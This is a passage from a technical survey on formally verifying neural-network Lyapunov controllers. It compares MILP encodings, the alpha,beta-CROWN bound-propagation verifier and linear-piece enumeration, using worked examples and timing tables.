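f(corner) − λ·Σ(xᵢ − cornerᵢ) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(corner) + λ·Σ(xᵢ − cornerᵢ)

For the sine of an angle, over a cell 0.1 radians wide, these two bounds end up 0.2 apart. If the sine curves in only one direction within the cell, a chord and a tangent also bound it, and they are at most about 0.00125 apart. Halving the cell's width halves the first gap but quarters the second. Wu and colleagues start with fairly few cells and split one only if the MILP returns a counterexample that doesn't hold under the real equations.

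Smaller cells also make more neurons stable without retraining. Suppose a one-dimensional region runs from −2 to 2 and three neurons switch at −1, 0 and 1. A MILP for the whole region needs three binary variables, while four cells of width 1 need none.

With n state variables, however, halving every side of a box turns one problem into 2ⁿ. The worst-case number of cases therefore falls only if more than n binary variables disappear from each smaller box, where n is 2 for a pendulum and 12 for a 3D quadrotor. Halving only one side turns one problem into two, so the worst-case number falls if more than one binary variable disappears from each half.

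Sparse weights make splitting more effective. If a square from −1 to 1 in both directions is divided into 100 equal cells, a neuron with input x₁ − 0.1 switches in 10 of them, while one with input x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 switches in 19 because its boundary runs diagonally. Pruning the weight on x₂ would nearly halve the number of cells in which the neuron needs a binary variable.

The encoding that Wu and colleagues describe loses much of this gain. They use interval arithmetic to bound every layer over the cell, take the largest absolute value M, and use −M and M as the bounds for every neuron. If M is 20, a neuron whose input lies between 0.1 and 2.1 gets bounds of −20 and 20, so it keeps its binary variable, and its relaxation has a gap of 10 at an input of zero, where the neuron's own bounds would leave no gap. Smaller cells may reduce M, but no neuron counts as stable. Their solver, CPLEX, may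 tighten these constants before it starts branching, but they don't report whether it did. Using each neuron's own bounds would take almost no extra computation, since interval arithmetic has already produced them.

The largest system Wu and colleagues report is a planar drone with six state variables, which took 13 ± 6 hours. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports an error in their code that invalidates this result. The proof was supposed to skip only states in which all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value, a tiny box around the equilibrium. The code skipped every state in which at least one variable is below 0.1 in absolute value, about 47 per cent of the region. Wu and colleagues corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues could not get the corrected version to finish training on the drone. The cart-pole is therefore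 the largest system for which this method has a valid proof.

Even the correct version of the proof leaves out the small box around the equilibrium. Outside the box, V must fall by at least a fixed ζ at each step, so a trajectory starting at x in the certified region reaches the box within about V(x)/ζ steps. Leaving out the box avoids the states where the decrease condition has no margin, but the proof then shows convergence only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

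### Tighter and partial MILPs

A tighter encoding can reduce branching without changing the region or the network. Suppose a neuron's input is b + t₁ + … + t_d, where each term tᵢ is a weight times an incoming value and lies between pᵢ and qᵢ. For any subset I of the terms, the neuron's output y satisfies

y ≤ Σ(tᵢ − pᵢ(1 − a)) over I + a·(b + Σqᵢ over the other terms)

If the neuron is off, a = 0 and the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative amounts tᵢ − pᵢ. If it is on, a = 1 and the right-hand side is the neuron's input with some terms replaced by their maxima. The inequality therefore holds in both cases. Putting all the terms in I, or none of them, gives the two upper bounds of the ordinary big-M encoding. The other subsets give additional cuts, such as y ≤ x₂ + 1 in the earlier two-input example.

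A neuron with 16 incoming weights has 65,536 of these inequalities, too many to add at once. The solver can instead solve the relaxation and then quickly find the most violated inequality by choosing the smaller of tᵢ − pᵢ(1 − a) and a·qᵢ for each term. A neuron pruned to three weights has only eight inequalities, so the solver can include them all, and a stable neuron needs none.

A partial MILP instead keeps binary variables for some unstable neurons and relaxes the rest, so there are fewer cases to check but the bound is looser. The proof is valid if the bound on the violation is still zero or below, but the result is inconclusive if the bound is positive. Liao and colleagues study how to choose which neurons keep binary variables in image classifiers.

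Whether a neuron can stay relaxed depends on how much error the proof can tolerate and on the neuron's outgoing weight, so smaller weights let more neurons stay relaxed. Suppose that V falls by at least 0.5 more than required throughout a cell. A relaxed neuron in the last hidden layer with bounds −2 and 3 can overstate its output by up to 1.2. If its outgoing weight is 0.1, this adds at most 0.12 to the violation, and the neuron can stay relaxed. If the weight is 1, the error could reach 1.2 and exceed the margin, so the neuron should probably keep its binary variable.

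There is no such margin at the equilibrium, so any relaxed neuron that can overstate the violation there makes the bound positive. A partial MILP over the whole region would then fail even if the margin is wide elsewhere. It makes more sense to encode every unstable neuron exactly in a small cell around the equilibrium and use partial MILPs for the other cells. Wu and colleagues' published encoding includes neither cuts nor partial relaxation, so their times don't show how much time either would save.

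### Propagating bounds instead of solving a MILP

The verifier α,β-CROWN splits boxes of states, as the last section explained, so it needs no binary variables. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how it bounds an expression such as the Lyapunov violation over one box:

1. Start from the expression and work backwards towards the state.
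2. At each ReLU, substitute a straight line that lies above or below it, depending on the sign of its coefficient.
3. At the state, the result is a single affine function, whose maximum over the box is easy to calculate.

Terms can cancel as these substitutions work backward through the network. In the earlier example, a neuron received max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1.5. Interval arithmetic gave its input an upper bound of 0.5, whereas the substitutions give −0.5, the same as linear programming. One pass takes about as long as calculating a gradient, and a graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The method also covers sines and products, so the machine's equations can be used directly instead of a dynamics network.

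Yang and colleagues compared this verifier with the MILP verifier of Wu and colleagues on the same trained networks. These times are for a single verification.

| System | α,β-CROWN (s) | MILP (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Path tracking | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Cart-pole | 129 | 448 |
| Planar drone, reduced region | 217 | 1,935 |

Most of the 11.3 seconds for the pendulum was start-up time. α,β-CROWN was nine times faster on the drone, but both verifiers checked only the reduced region from the faulty code.

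These results probably overstate the advantage over a well-built MILP. Wu and colleagues' encoding uses one loose constant for every neuron, and α,β-CROWN runs on a GPU. Yang and colleagues also check an easier condition. The next state has to stay inside the box, but V has to fall only at states where V(x) < ρ, because states with a higher V are outside the certified region. This mattered a lot for their 2D quadrotor, because gradient search kept finding violations during training when they required V to fall throughout the box.

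Although Yang and colleagues write that MILP solvers can't directly handle a region defined by V in this way, if V is a ReLU network, the MILP already contains V(x), and V(x) ≤ ρ adds only one linear constraint. Separate MILPs could check that the next state stays in the box without needing the second copy of V. Adding V(x) ≤ ρ could also tighten bounds computed by linear programming, which might make more neurons stable without retraining.

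The largest system in their experiments is a 2D quadrotor with eight state variables. It measures distances with a laser sensor and has to estimate the rest of its state. The controller and the network that estimates the state each have two layers of eight neurons, and V is quadratic.

Stable neurons help α,β-CROWN because the substitution for them is exact, so fewer boxes need splitting. Li and colleagues note that splitting a box also makes its neurons more likely to be stable. Small weights tighten the substitutions for the remaining neurons. Yang and colleagues add an L1 penalty during training to make verification easier, but they report no runs without it. Scattered zeros are unlikely to make each pass much faster, since GPUs usually multiply whole matrices, zeros included, but removing neurons would shrink those matrices.

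Shi and colleagues also used this verifier to measure the large speedups they achieved by training on bounds. Replacing the MILP therefore doesn't remove the benefit of reshaping the networks.

### Listing the linear pieces

Hyperlyve, like the barrier-function verifier SEEV, checks the affine pieces of a ReLU network one at a time. In the first paper on it, Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) treat networks with one hidden layer and continuous-time systems. V has a constant gradient ∇V within each piece, which simplifies both conditions. An affine function takes its minimum over a piece at a corner, so if V is positive at every corner other than the equilibrium, it is positive throughout the piece except at the equilibrium. For the decrease condition, the verifier maximises ∇V·f(x) over the piece, where f here gives the rate of change of the state.

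The paper compares Hyperlyve with α,β-CROWN, not with a MILP, and the test systems have no neural controller.

| System | State variables | Neurons in V | Pieces | Hyperlyve (s) | α,β-CROWN (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic decay | 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 115 | 740 |
| Coupled oscillators, valid V | 4 | 80 | 876,655 | 1,519 | over 7,200 |
| Coupled oscillators, invalid V | 4 | 80 | 1,021,050 | 1,426 | 1,458 |

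The two verifiers don't offer the same guarantee. This version of Hyperlyve maximises ∇V·f(x) with a search that is guaranteed to find the true maximum only as the number of samples goes to infinity. The ten-variable system is also simpler than it sounds, because each variable shrinks towards zero independently of the others and V is the sum of their absolute values.

In the second paper, Yarbrough and colleagues replace the search with branch and bound inside each piece and prove that the resulting test is sound and complete. They also extend the method to deep networks and report listing the pieces over 150 times faster than competing enumeration tools. They allow a neural controller in the closed loop but assume that the loop's dynamics are continuously differentiable. A ReLU controller generally meets this requirement only if none of its neurons switches in the region, which is a strong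 reason to make them stable.

Fewer switching neurons also mean fewer pieces. In four dimensions, 80 neurons in one layer can create at most 1,666,981 pieces, while 40 can create at most 102,091, about a sixteenth as many. Sparse weights can lower the maximum even if all 80 neurons switch. If each neuron depends on only one state variable, with 20 neurons per variable, the neurons' boundaries form a grid of at most 21⁴ = 194,481 pieces.

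These counts also help explain why a MILP solver rarely comes near its worst case. Eighty binary variables have about 10²⁴ combinations, but at most 1.7 million of them correspond to actual states in this example. The solver can discard the others once their constraints contradict each other.

Enumeration is less attractive for the discrete-time systems that most of the MILP studies use. The next state may lie in a different piece from the current one, so the verifier has to check pairs of pieces. A thousand pieces form up to a million pairs, although a short time step rules out most of them.

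### When is an exact MILP still worth solving?

A MILP makes the most sense for a machine with many state variables and few unstable neurons, because it branches on neurons instead of splitting the state space. The 3D quadrotor of Dai and colleagues has twelve state variables, four more than the largest system of Yang and colleagues, although the quadrotor proof covers only a small region and a network model. Halving every side of a twelve-dimensional box once produces 4,096 boxes, as many as the cases twelve binary variables can create. Regularizers and pruning strengthen the case for a MILP here because they reduce the number of neurons but not state variables.

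The choice of proof method also depends on the machine's model. If the model is exactly piecewise affine, as for a linear system or a simple contact with a wall, a MILP represents the whole control loop without error. For smooth equations in a few dimensions, bound propagation is the better first choice. A MILP is also useful for training that directly lowers the worst violation, because such training needs the true maximum in every round.

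An exact MILP is also useful at the equilibrium. Suppose that a neuron in the next-state copy of V has the input x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are measured from the equilibrium. In a box where both range from 0 to r, this input lies between −r and r, so the relaxation can overstate the neuron's output at the equilibrium by r/2. Halving the box halves the error but never removes it, and the decrease condition has no margin at the equilibrium to absorb it. Li and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in their example. A MILP removes the error by splitting once into the neuron's active and inactive cases. If the neuron's input were only x₁, splitting the box at the equilibrium would be enough, so sparse weights also help here.

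Given these strengths, the methods could be used together. Gradient search can find most counterexamples during training, and bound propagation can then settle most of the region. The boxes it leaves undecided are likely to be small and close to the equilibrium. Few neurons should switch inside them, so a MILP with separate bounds for each neuron would have few binary variables to branch on.
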